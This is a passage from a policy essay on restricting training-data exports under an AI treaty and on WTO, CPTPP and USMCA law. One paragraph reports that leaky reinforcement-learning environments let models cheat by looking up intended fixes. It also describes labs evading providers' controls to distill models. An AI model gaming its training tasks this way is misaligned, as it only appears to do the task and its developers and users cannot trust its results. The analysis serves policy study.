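Researchers have measured how far this goes. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models, many of them on text they repeated several times. They found that repeated text is worth roughly

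D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))],

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. Reading everything four times (R = 3) is worth about 3.7 times as much fresh text, so the first few repeats are nearly as good as new data. However many times the developer repeats the text, the total never exceeds 16.4 times the original.

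Later work has found better ways to use computing power when data is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues used larger models, penalised large weights much more heavily than usual, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that this approach, at its limit, needed about a fifth as much text as an ordinary one. Their datasets were small, around 200 million tokens, but they predict that the advantage persists with more data. These methods all use extra computing power, which Chinese labs say they lack. A data ban would therefore harm a country more if it was also short of chips.

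Code is the easiest kind of post-training data to replace. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated method that starts with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs. Software selects the changes that fixed a clearly described problem and came with a test, and a language model works out how to install each program. The software then runs the tests before and after the fix, and keeps the task only if the fix makes a failing test pass without breaking anything else, which yielded 21,336 tasks. A language model can also create many more tasks by putting bugs into working programs. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

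Office work is harder to copy from public sources, because companies do not post their internal files online with a marked answer for each assignment. Chinese developers do have some such data. 黄 and 王 (2026), in *AI 数据公司凶猛*, describe an AI app founder whose friend at DeepSeek advised him to stop making products and sell his data. A record of a user's actions can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $430), and a complete record of a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan. Chinese buyers are evidently willing to pay about as much as American buyers.

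Quality is a bigger problem. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (Z Finance, 2026) describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through a chain of subcontractors, leaving the workers 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. About 5% of the data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding. Chinese labs now test vendors by training models with and without their data, and blacklist those whose data doesn't help.

Bad environments can also teach a model to cheat. A coding environment might include the program's later history, where the model can look up the fix it is supposed to write. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports such leaks in two-thirds of the environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model. These mistakes waste computing power as well as data. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that labs spend about $2,400 on computing per reinforcement learning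 task, more than most tasks cost to buy. At that rate, a lab that trained on 10,000 tasks would waste about $7 million of computing if 30% of them were useless.

This supports Dagher's view that outsiders would struggle to match American vendors, though he overstates it. He quotes Lambert as finding "almost no data industry" in China, but Lambert's own account is more qualified. It says that Chinese researchers described domestic vendors as relatively poor and often preferred to build data themselves. ByteDance and Alibaba have their own labelling teams, and researchers elsewhere spend much of their time making environments. American labs are also bringing this work in-house, partly to save the vendors' margin and partly to keep their plans secret.

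Buyers can also change vendors quickly when they have to. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta invested in it in 2025, several labs mostly stopped using it because they did not want Meta to learn what data they were ordering, and Surge, Mercor and others took over much of the work. Switching would help an outside lab less, because the replacements were also largely American and a treaty ban would cover them all at once.

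### Learning from the members' models

The cheapest substitute for an expert's demonstration may be an answer from a leading AI model. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies called distillation itself legitimate but objected to the companies misusing accounts and evading providers' controls.

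CyberScoop quotes the agencies' stronger claim that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and distillation a common, neutral practice. The spokesperson also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

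The ministry did not dispute that Chinese labs use distillation, so the disagreement is mainly about whether their methods were improper and how much they relied on them. The reported volume is consistent with heavy use in post-training. A billion tokens is a tiny fraction of a pretraining dataset, but at 5,000 tokens per answer it amounts to 200,000 worked examples. Still, calling distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy is a strong claim that does not fit easily with their large purchases of data, their in-house environments or DeepSeek's published work on training methods.

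Distillation also works with a country's own models. DeepSeek reported in its 2025 paper on R1 that it had used the model to produce about 800,000 examples for training smaller models. After this training, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, compared with 47.0% when the same starting model was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. An outside state with one strong model can therefore transfer many of that model's abilities to other models without any data from member states.

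A teacher model's answers are less useful to a lab that wants to overtake the teacher. The lab needs tasks that the teacher cannot yet do and a reliable way to grade attempts at them. Leading models can help write these tasks and grading methods, but experts and well-built environments are hardest to replace in this work. A ban on made-to-order data might do little to stop a lab in an outside state from following the leaders, but more to stop it from passing them in a particular skill.

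### Seeing and stopping the flow

Officials could monitor data vendors more easily than chatbots. A vendor sells a few large contracts, often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and works with each customer for months, so it has time to check who owns the customer and what the data is for.

These checks would have to cover more companies than Dagher's four. An investigation by the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to work for Chinese labs, though the evidence varied and did not show that all nine had sold environments. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 startups that build environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. A company that small may have nobody who knows export law. Vendors can also operate from several countries. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans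 Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The Australian company Appen already serves Chinese developers, so the treaty would need Australia's cooperation too.

A check on the customer's address would miss foreign subsidiaries. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed supplying AI to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. If Singapore joined the treaty, a vendor could sell training tasks to one of these units as it would to any local business, unless the rule required checking the parent company. Officials would also have to track who owns the vendors. Hovde warns that a foreign investor in an American annotation company might gain access to its data, and proposes that the Commerce Department monitor the industry.

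Competitors might help with enforcement. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reports that the founders of two rival vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Rivals stand to gain from such accusations, so officials could use them to decide whom to inspect but not as proof.

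Checking customers would not stop intruders from stealing a vendor's data or copying its environments. In 2026 Mercor suffered a breach involving 4 terabytes of data, after which Meta suspended work with it. A treaty would therefore also need security standards for vendors, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose.

Registering datasets would give officials a better record of who holds them. A vendor could file a description of each dataset, a list of customers and a digital fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the file. If a copy turned up elsewhere, investigators could check its fingerprint against the register. But changing a single character changes an ordinary fingerprint completely. Some kinds still match after small edits, but not after thorough rewriting. Officials also couldn't use the register to find a copy on a private server in an outside state, because nobody there would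 have to report it.

Hidden markers could help trace leaks that a register would miss. Hausenloy and colleagues propose canary tokens to help data producers detect unauthorised use of their data. A vendor could adapt the idea by putting a different marker in each customer's copy. The simulated insurance office sold to Zurich might include the name of a fictitious roofing company that appears in no other copy. If a Brazilian model later produced that name when asked about the insurer's suppliers, its developer would probably have trained it on the Zurich copy.

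Markers work best in text that the model learns to predict, such as written demonstrations. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens the model's own successful actions, so the model may not learn a name placed in a background file. A developer who suspected a marker could also have another model rewrite the files, so markers would catch careless copying more often than determined copying.

The companies that run leading models face a much harder problem because they have millions of users. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the company has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong together. Stricter limits would stop more distillation but also block more ordinary customers.

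Nobody can run customer checks on open repositories. Vendors such as Prime Intellect publish training environments for anyone to use, and the public-domain exclusion in most export controls would let them continue. Removing the exclusion would force member states to police every code-sharing site, and copies already abroad would remain there.

### A comparison with remote access to chips

Developers can also move their own data to chips in another country. A Chinese lab might rent a data centre in Malaysia, send its dataset there, and bring the trained model home. A ban on sending members' data to outside states would not apply, because the data would belong to the lab. The United States tried to prevent this in November 2026 with a control on the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) states that the rule should prevent companies from evading chip restrictions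 through remote computing in third countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes a rule that requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The rule also covers later changes in use, so a data centre's owner cannot buy chips to serve a local bank and then freely rent them to a Chinese lab. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for sending the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

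"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800 units, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. Officials count linked data centres together, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by splitting the work.

A treaty restricting data could copy the practice of judging customers by their ultimate parent and applying the control when the use changes, but not the threshold, because data has no comparable unit.

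The same American rule formally removed the January 2025 control on model weights, which had never been enforced. A lab outside the treaty that trained a model abroad would therefore not face that control when it brought the weights home.

### Delay or pressure to join

Higher prices alone would not hold back a large lab. If replacing American data cost twice as much, each of the six Chinese labs would spend an extra $83 million a year on average. By comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Lost research time, lower-quality data and wasted chips would be more serious problems.

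These costs could delay development, though probably not for long. 黄 and 王 estimate that China's data vendors are about six months to a year behind those in Silicon Valley. If domestic vendors kept improving, a complete ban might hold back the skills that depend on this data by roughly that long. The effect would begin slowly because labs reuse the environments they already own. For example, once a model has mastered the first tasks in a simulated accounting program, the lab can write harder tasks for the same program.

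A ban might also help Chinese vendors catch up. Dagher argues that American vendors owe their lead to years of repeat orders and feedback from labs. If member states stopped selling, both would go to Chinese vendors, and the ban would shield China's data industry from foreign competition, much as a protective tariff would.

Z Finance puts the core budget for high-end data in China at 1 to 2 billion yuan. Chinese labs reportedly spend $500 million (around 3.5 billion yuan) with American vendors. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of data, but even part of that spending would be a substantial boost to Chinese data vendors.

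China's data industry is already growing without a ban. In September 2026, the vendor UniPat, less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating an investment of about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba as the main investor. Kourabi and Patel say that Chinese venture capital firms are trying to build cheaper competitors to American vendors. A ban would speed up this growth, while continued American sales might slow it by taking customers from the new firms, but the size of either effect is unknown.

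The debate over chips offers some guidance. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* models the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms. It estimates that with strict enforcement of chip controls, the gap would be twelvefold in 2027 instead of sixfold. By 2030, the gap under strict enforcement would be seventeenfold if China struggled to expand its own chip production but only fivefold if the expansion went well. Under a looser policy, it would be fivefold or threefold.

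Strict controls combined with successful Chinese production therefore lead to about the same result as loose controls combined with weak production. If the controls caused the Chinese success, as their opponents argue they might, most of their benefit would disappear by 2030. This risk is greater for data, because building an advanced chip industry takes many years and extremely complex machinery, while a data vendor can start with software engineers, experts and access to a good model.

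A data ban would also put little pressure on most governments to join the treaty. If joining meant limiting its whole AI industry, China would give up far more by joining than the $500 million of data its labs buy. The ban would barely affect countries with few AI labs, because they mainly use models that others have trained. The pressure would be greatest on a country with an ambitious lab and plenty of chips, but too few local experts to produce good training data. Even that country's government might prefer recruiting experts abroad to joining. Access to chips gives outside states a stronger reason to join, which helps explain why the published treaty drafts rely on it.

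### Results for different types of data

How well the four premises hold varies greatly with the type of data. The table gives judgements for a treaty that includes the United States and most other countries with large data vendors.

| Type of data | Do outsiders need it from members? | Can they replace it? | Can members stop it? | Likely effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages and code | Rarely | They already have copies | No | Almost none |
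| Coding tasks with automatic tests | Sometimes | Mostly, using public code | Partly | Small |
| Simulated workplaces and expert demonstrations | Often, at present | Yes, with delay and lower quality | Most direct sales | A delay of months in some skills |
| Answers from leading models | Often, to catch up | Partly, using their own models | Only partly | Uncertain, possibly larger |
| Unpublished results of dangerous experiments | Sometimes | Mainly by repeating the experiments | Often | Potentially large for one dangerous ability |

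Simulated workplaces and expert demonstrations are therefore the best target for drafters who want to slow AI development in general. Members would gain most from withholding the newest and hardest tasks, because outsiders have had no time to copy them. Banning sales of older material would mostly lead outside customers to buy from vendors in their own countries. The delay would shrink if outside labs could still collect large numbers of answers from the members' models, so withholding data would work better alongside limits on that collection.

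Unpublished experimental results are a better target for drafters concerned with a particular danger. Suppose a laboratory has measured how hundreds of changes to a virus affect its ability to infect human cells. An outside developer could use a chatbot to estimate these results, but would have to repeat the experiments to get reliable measurements. Few institutions hold such data, and many already restrict access to it. Withholding it could keep a model from learning one dangerous skill, though the model would continue to improve at everything else.

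Practice environments can be dangerous too. EconoTimes reports that ChinaTalk raised the possibility that environments for cybersecurity and biology could be misused, but did not establish that American vendors had sold any to Chinese labs. The danger from ordinary coding tasks is less clear, since training on them does not necessarily teach a model to break into computers. A treaty could require a licence for environments that specifically train dangerous skills, even if its members decided a wider ban on coding data was not worth the trouble.

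## Whether such controls would be lawful under trade agreements

A ban on ordinary data sales might do little to slow outside labs, but it could still lead an outside state to bring a trade case. Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have promised not to restrict each other's trade in certain ways. Panels of trade experts hear complaints that a member has broken these promises. No panel has ruled on an export ban on training data, so any answer must rely on the wording of the agreements and on disputes about other products.

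Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Canada has joined the AI treaty and Brazil has not. Canadian officials refuse to let the vendor in Toronto sell its simulated insurance office to the company in São Paulo. The lab in Zurich bought the same files without needing a licence, because the treaty's parties consider Swiss rules equivalent to their own. All three countries are WTO members, and Brazil brings a case against Canada.

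### Whether the dataset is a good or a service

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. Brazil would much rather argue its case under the GATT, which has far stricter rules on exports.

If the vendor ships the files on a hard drive, the drive is a good, and a WTO panel would probably apply the GATT to the files on it. In 1997 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, applied the GATT to a Canadian tax on magazines, although Canada argued that the tax was about advertising services.

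The answer is less clear if the company downloads the same files. WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether a download is a good, a service or something else. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, describes the classification of generative AI as an unresolved choice that determines which rules apply. Training data has the same classification problem.

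A panel would most likely treat the download as a service. Peng (2023) notes that WTO rulings have applied the GATS to digital ways of delivering services that appeared after members signed it in 1994. She doubts, however, that judges should decide whether the old lists of services cover new kinds of digital trade. Those lists include database services and data processing, but nothing that clearly describes a simulated insurance company with an attached grader. Soprana, in a thesis at Bocconi University, similarly concludes that AI policies in general fall under the GATS if they affect trade in services, but that how far the agreement limits them depends partly on how the service is classified.

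Lawyers could also describe the sale as a licence of intellectual property. That would not help Brazil, because the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) requires members to protect copyright and trade secrets but does not require them to let the owners sell them abroad.

### What Canada owes Brazil

If the simulated office is a good, Brazil has a strong case. GATT Article XI forbids members to ban or restrict exports to each other, except through duties and taxes, and explicitly covers export licences. Article I requires that any advantage a member gives to exports bound for one country go "immediately and unconditionally" to the same product bound for any WTO member. Canada refused a licence for São Paulo but did not require one for Zurich, so it would appear to have breached both articles.

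The WTO's Appellate Body has applied these rules to industrial inputs before. In 2014 it ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths, metals that manufacturers elsewhere needed for magnets and electronics. China argued that the quotas conserved a natural resource, but they restricted foreign buyers without a matching restriction on Chinese ones.

If the simulated office is a service, Canada may have broken no rule. The GATS has no general ban on export restrictions. Its equal-treatment rule, Article II, protects the "services and service suppliers" of other members, but here the supplier is Canadian and the Brazilian company is the customer. Market access commitments would not help Brazil either, because they only oblige a country to let foreign suppliers into its own market for the services it has listed, and Brazil is complaining about a restriction on exports from Canada.

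Brazil would probably reply that the company in São Paulo is also a service supplier, since it sells AI agents, perhaps to Canadian insurers, and competes with the lab in Zurich. Canada would then be treating it worse than a Swiss supplier by denying it a training tool that the Zurich lab could buy freely. This argument is reasonable because Article II applies to measures that merely affect trade in services, but it would work only if the company served Canadian customers or realistically planned to.

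*Personal Data Transfer* argues that the European Union's limits on sending personal data abroad may breach GATS rules on equal treatment and market access, though the general exceptions may justify them. These limits directly affect foreign suppliers, because a company that cannot receive European customers' data may be unable to serve those customers. A ban on selling training data, by contrast, mainly affects foreign buyers.

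Canada could also argue that the two AI companies are not alike, because the Swiss one works under safety rules that Brazil does not have. Argentina made a similar distinction when it imposed tougher tax and financial rules on suppliers from countries that did not share tax information. Panama complained, and a panel found in 2015 that Argentina had discriminated. The Appellate Body set that finding aside in 2016 because the panel had not properly established that the suppliers were alike, but it did not rule that they were different. It is therefore still uncertain whether a country's regulations can make its companies "unlike" others.

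Brazil could avoid these difficulties more simply if the company ordered the files on a hard drive, since the treaty clause covers drives as well as downloads. If Canadian officials refused that order too, Brazil could bring its case under the GATT.

### The general exceptions

A country that has broken one of these rules can still win a dispute if an exception applies. GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV allow measures *necessary* to protect public morals or human life or health. The GATS also allows measures necessary to maintain public order, but only when there is a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

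To decide whether a measure is necessary, panels weigh how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how much trade it restricts. They then ask whether a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same aim. Under this test, Canada could defend a ban on exporting measurements of how well modified viruses infect human cells. The danger to life is specific, few legitimate buyers would lose anything important, and outsiders could not easily get the results elsewhere.

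A ban on selling the simulated insurance office is much harder to defend. Canada would have to explain how training an agent to settle claims endangers life. It could argue that better agents add to the general risk from advanced AI. Scientists wouldn't all have to agree, because the Appellate Body said in a 2001 dispute over asbestos that governments may rely in good faith on a qualified minority opinion. But Canada would still have to show that the ban reduces the risk. If the ban is likely to delay only a few office skills by some months, Brazil could argue that it contributes too little. Brazil could also suggest an alternative, such as allowing the sale if Canadian auditors can check what the company trains.

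Even a necessary measure must satisfy the opening paragraph, or *chapeau*, of the exceptions. It bars countries from applying a measure in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that disguises a restriction on trade. In the Argentine dispute, the panel accepted the aim of fighting tax evasion but found that Argentina had treated some countries favourably even though they could not yet supply the information. In a 2007 ruling, the Appellate Body found that Brazil could not ban imports of retreaded tyres on health grounds while exempting its regional trade partners for reasons unrelated to health.

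An equivalence finding could help Canada if the parties applied the same test to every country. If Brazil had rules as strict as Switzerland's but the parties never assessed them, Canada would probably lose. A special exemption for one powerful outside state, like the one nuclear exporters gave India, would damage Canada's case even more.

A WTO panel ruling from January 2026 suggests how closely panels will examine a government's motives. China had challenged American tax credits that gave a bonus to renewable energy projects built with American steel and components. Naidu (2026) explains in *Into the Void* that the United States did not dispute that the bonus broke WTO rules. According to *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*, a note from the American Society of International Law, its only defence was that the credits protected American public morals from China's unfair trade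 practices.

The panel examined the law's text, history and structure. It found that the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and senators had talked about energy security, supply chains and manufacturing, but not morals. Projects that used foreign steel still received the basic credit, which made little sense if the steel was morally objectionable. The steel rule also applied to steel from Japan, Canada and the European Union, which the United States did not accuse of the same practices.

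Brazil's lawyers could make similar arguments about the data ban. They would look for speeches in which Canadian ministers promised to keep Canada's AI industry ahead. They would also ask why the Zurich lab may train an agent on the 600 tasks and sell it in São Paulo if the tasks are too dangerous for a Brazilian company to have. Canada's answer would be stronger if the treaty also limited what its own labs could build.

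### The security exception

Canada might prefer the security exception in GATT Article XXI(b), which has no chapeau about discrimination. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or other goods meant for a military establishment, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the first panel report to interpret the exception, quotes it in full.

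GATS Article XIV *bis* is nearly the same. It refers to services instead of goods supplied to a military establishment, and it also requires governments to tell other members about their security measures as fully as they can.

The military clause would let Canada refuse to sell labelled drone footage to a foreign army, or to a company buying for one. It would not cover an insurance simulation for a commercial lab, at least without evidence that the lab worked for the armed forces. To withhold the simulation, Canada would instead have to argue that there was an emergency.

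The 2019 dispute arose after Russia restricted road and rail shipments from Ukraine across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that once it had invoked the exception, the panel could not review its actions at all. The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the three situations would serve no purpose if each government could decide for itself whether they existed. It then asked four questions, which one can put to Canada as well:

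1. **Was there an emergency?** The panel decides this objectively. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic quarrels are not enough unless they affect military interests or public order.
2. **Did the government act during the emergency?** This is a matter of dates.
3. **Has the government identified its essential security interests in good faith?** These concern protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the government must explain them.
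4. **Could the measure plausibly protect those interests?** If it could, the government itself decides whether the measure is necessary.

The panel ruled in Russia's favour. It noted that the UN General Assembly had recognised the situation as involving armed conflict and that several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. Because the danger at the border was obvious, the panel accepted a very thin explanation from Russia, which had described the crisis partly through a "hypothetical question".

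Later panels used broadly the same approach, but the American cases show that it is hard to qualify for a security exception without a serious conflict. The Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* summarises the outcomes and their legal status.

| Dispute | What the government did | Did the panel find an emergency? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) | Restricted Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Yes | Russia won, and WTO members adopted the report |
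| Saudi Arabia – IPRs (2020) | Failed to protect a Qatari broadcaster's rights from piracy | Yes | Saudi Arabia partly succeeded, and the two countries ended the dispute before adoption |
| US – Steel and Aluminium Products (2022) | Put tariffs on metal imports | No | The United States lost and appealed |
| US – Origin Marking Requirement (2022) | Made importers label Hong Kong goods as Chinese | No | The United States lost and appealed |

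The fourth question decided the Saudi case. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar, and the panel accepted that this could explain why Saudi Arabia kept a Qatari company from hiring Saudi lawyers, but it could not see how refusing to prosecute a commercial pirate protected Saudi security.

According to *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024), the panels in the steel cases looked for an emergency "equally grave or severe" as war in its effect on international relations. The panel on origin marking asked whether American relations with Hong Kong had reached a "point of breakdown". *Walking on Thin Ice* (2023), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls this a "gravity test". In its report, WTO (2022), the panel concluded that the United States had not shown an emergency. It also held that a government relying on the exception has to say which of the three situations it means and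 prove that it exists.

These tests are stricter than the one in the Russian case, which did mention "heightened tension". But the later reports are all unadopted or under appeal, so a new panel would be freer to depart from them.

### AI risk without a political crisis

Canada and Brazil have normal diplomatic relations, so Canada would need to argue that advanced AI is itself an emergency, and it would probably lose. The panel on origin marking reasoned that an emergency "in international relations" must directly concern relations between states or other international actors. A technology would not meet that test merely because scientists thought it could kill millions of people.

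The treaty's duration would be another problem, because the panel understood an emergency as a serious situation that requires urgent action, and a treaty might restrict data for decades. Canada could answer that the danger is growing and governments have little time to act, but it would have to explain why the emergency had no foreseeable end.

Canada would have a better case if AI had already caused a confrontation. If a lab in another state outside the treaty seemed close to building superintelligence, and several governments threatened to destroy its data centre, that would be a crisis between states in any ordinary sense. The WTO panel on origin marking noted that the exception refers to international relations in general, not only to those between the two countries in the dispute, so Canada might not need to have quarrelled with Brazil. It would still have to explain how blocking a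 sale to São Paulo protected Canadians, for instance with evidence that the Brazilian company had passed earlier datasets to the lab.

Canada could perhaps rely on the crisis even if the treaty's parties had helped to cause it. The panel in the Russian case said it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. This seems risky as a general rule, because a group of countries could threaten an outsider and then use the resulting tension to justify trade restrictions. A panel could limit such abuse by applying the duty of good faith.

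The exception therefore fits a ban aimed at a hostile state much better than one that automatically covers every country outside the treaty, because most of those countries will have friendly relations with most of the parties.

### The American view that each state judges for itself

The United States has long rejected this reasoning. In its *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2022), the Office of the US Trade Representative argued that WTO members never agreed to legal review of how they protect their essential security. On this view, Canada would only have to invoke the exception, and the panel could not examine the matter further.

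The American position relies on the phrase "which it considers necessary". The panel in the Russian case agreed that this phrase lets a government decide what is necessary, but not whether an emergency exists. The panel also looked at the 1947 negotiations, where an American delegate explained that the drafters had tried to limit the exception because one covering any security measure "would permit anything under the sun".

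In March 2026 the United States proposed an official interpretation of the WTO security exceptions for goods, services and intellectual property. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reproduces the text. Under it, each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether an emergency existed, and a panel would only record that the member had invoked the exception. The interpretation would need the support of three-quarters of WTO members.

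The Biden administration had made a similar proposal in December 2024 but suggested that the country that lost trade could bring a *non-violation* complaint. Such a complaint claims that a lawful measure has taken away a benefit the country could reasonably have expected. If Brazil won such a complaint, Canada could keep its ban but would have to negotiate some compensation. It is unclear whether the Trump administration supports this idea.

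A compensation rule would suit an AI treaty fairly well. Governments that sincerely feared a catastrophe would keep their ban even if a trade panel ruled against it, but they might agree to compensate Brazil by lowering tariffs on its steel or oranges. Without such a remedy, the American interpretation would mostly benefit powerful countries. Naidu warns that it would create a "zone of immunity" for countries with enough geopolitical weight to describe their industrial policy as security.

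### Why the AI treaty could not settle the matter

Canada could not defend the ban by saying that the AI treaty required it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two countries cannot take away the rights of a third without its consent. If two states belong to one treaty and only one of them joins a later treaty, the earlier one still governs their relations with each other. Brazil has not joined the AI treaty, so it would keep its WTO rights against Canada.

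The parties could promise not to bring WTO cases against one another, but that would not bind Brazil. They could also write into the treaty that it prevails over all trade agreements. Canada would then have to break one of two conflicting obligations.

The parties could ask the WTO for a *waiver*, which suspends particular obligations. The WTO's founding agreement allows this in exceptional circumstances if three-quarters of the members agree, although members normally look for consensus. The decision must state the reasons, conditions and end date, and members review waivers that last more than a year annually.

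The best precedent is the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003. Participating countries trade rough diamonds only with each other, to keep rebel groups from selling them to pay for wars. This meant refusing to trade diamonds with WTO members outside the scheme, so several participants obtained a waiver from the GATT rules on equal treatment and export restrictions. WTO members have renewed the waiver several times.

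A WTO waiver for restrictions on training data would be harder to get than the one for conflict diamonds. Few governments wanted to defend the diamond trade, but outside states with AI industries would be voting on a measure aimed at them. An AI treaty with nearly universal membership could probably obtain a waiver, but a coalition led by a few rich countries probably could not. A narrow waiver for data on biological weapons might be easier to get. Without a waiver, the parties might rely on other governments choosing not to sue. No country has brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with countries outside the treaty.

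A UN Security Council decision would give states stronger legal grounds for such controls. The WTO's security exceptions also cover action that a member takes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, and under the Charter these obligations prevail over other treaties. If the Council ordered all states to stop supplying training data to a named lab, Canada could obey without breaching WTO law. A General Assembly resolution would not have the same effect because it is only a recommendation, though it could be evidence of an emergency.

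Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, may already help. It requires all states to control exports of materials and technology for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so Canada could cite it when blocking data that would help someone build such a weapon. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto a wider ban. A permanent member outside the AI treaty, as the earlier discussion assumed China would be, would almost certainly veto it.

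### Free-flow-of-data clauses

Many newer trade agreements cover data, commonly with promises to let it cross borders and to avoid data localisation, subject to exceptions for aims such as privacy (Meltzer 2023, *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*). Meltzer wants governments to go further and use trade agreements to widen access to data and computing power for AI, which is roughly the opposite of what the AI treaty would do.

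Brazil does not belong to the main agreements of this kind that bind Canada. Suppose instead that the buyer is in Mexico, which has also stayed outside the AI treaty. Canada and Mexico both belong to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement among countries around the Pacific and the United Kingdom, and to the USMCA, their agreement with the United States.

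CPTPP Article 14.11 requires each country to allow electronic transfers of information across borders when they are part of a covered company's business. USMCA Article 19.11 forbids countries from prohibiting or restricting such transfers. The Toronto vendor is a service supplier sending files to a customer, so both articles seem to cover the sale. Mexico's case would be stronger than Brazil's claim under the GATS because Mexico would not need to argue about whether the files are goods, or whether its company is a supplier or a buyer.

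Both agreements let Canada restrict data for a legitimate public policy aim, provided the restriction does not discriminate arbitrarily, act as a disguised barrier to trade, or go further than the aim requires. These conditions closely resemble those in the WTO's general exceptions, so the simulated insurance office would face the same difficulties.

The security exceptions in the CPTPP and the USMCA are much broader than the WTO's. They let a country apply measures that it considers necessary to protect its own essential security interests, and they aren't limited to situations such as war or an emergency. The American government cites agreements like these as evidence that countries want to decide for themselves what their security requires. If Canada invoked this exception against Mexico in good faith, it would probably win, even with no crisis between them. Mexico might still win at the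 WTO over the same files on a hard drive, because the GATT's exception is narrower.

Southeast Asian countries have made weaker commitments so far. In the ASEAN Agreement on Electronic Commerce, in force since 2021, they recognise the importance of letting business information cross borders, subject to their own laws. A Digital Economy Framework Agreement would go further. Governments announced in October 2025 that they had largely finished negotiating it and hoped to sign in 2026. If Singapore joined the AI treaty and Indonesia did not, whether Singapore could refuse to supply data to Indonesian labs would depend largely on the final wording of the agreement's data clause and security exception.

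An AI treaty could include a clause in which its parties agree to interpret their regional trade agreements consistently with the treaty. That would work if every country in the regional agreement had also joined the treaty. If Canada had joined but Mexico had not, Canada would need Mexico's consent or would have to rely on the exceptions in their regional agreement.

### WTO rules on electronic commerce

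WTO members have not reached a global agreement on data flows, which could have made the law clearer. Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, a blog on international law in Switzerland, reports that 67 members have an Agreement on Electronic Commerce meant to provide common rules for digital trade. The Swiss government opened a public consultation on it in October 2026 that runs until 28 January 2027. Negotiators left out a general promise to let data flow freely after the United States withdrew its support for such a rule in 2023. Even if the agreement takes full effect, it will not settle whether Canada may block the sale.

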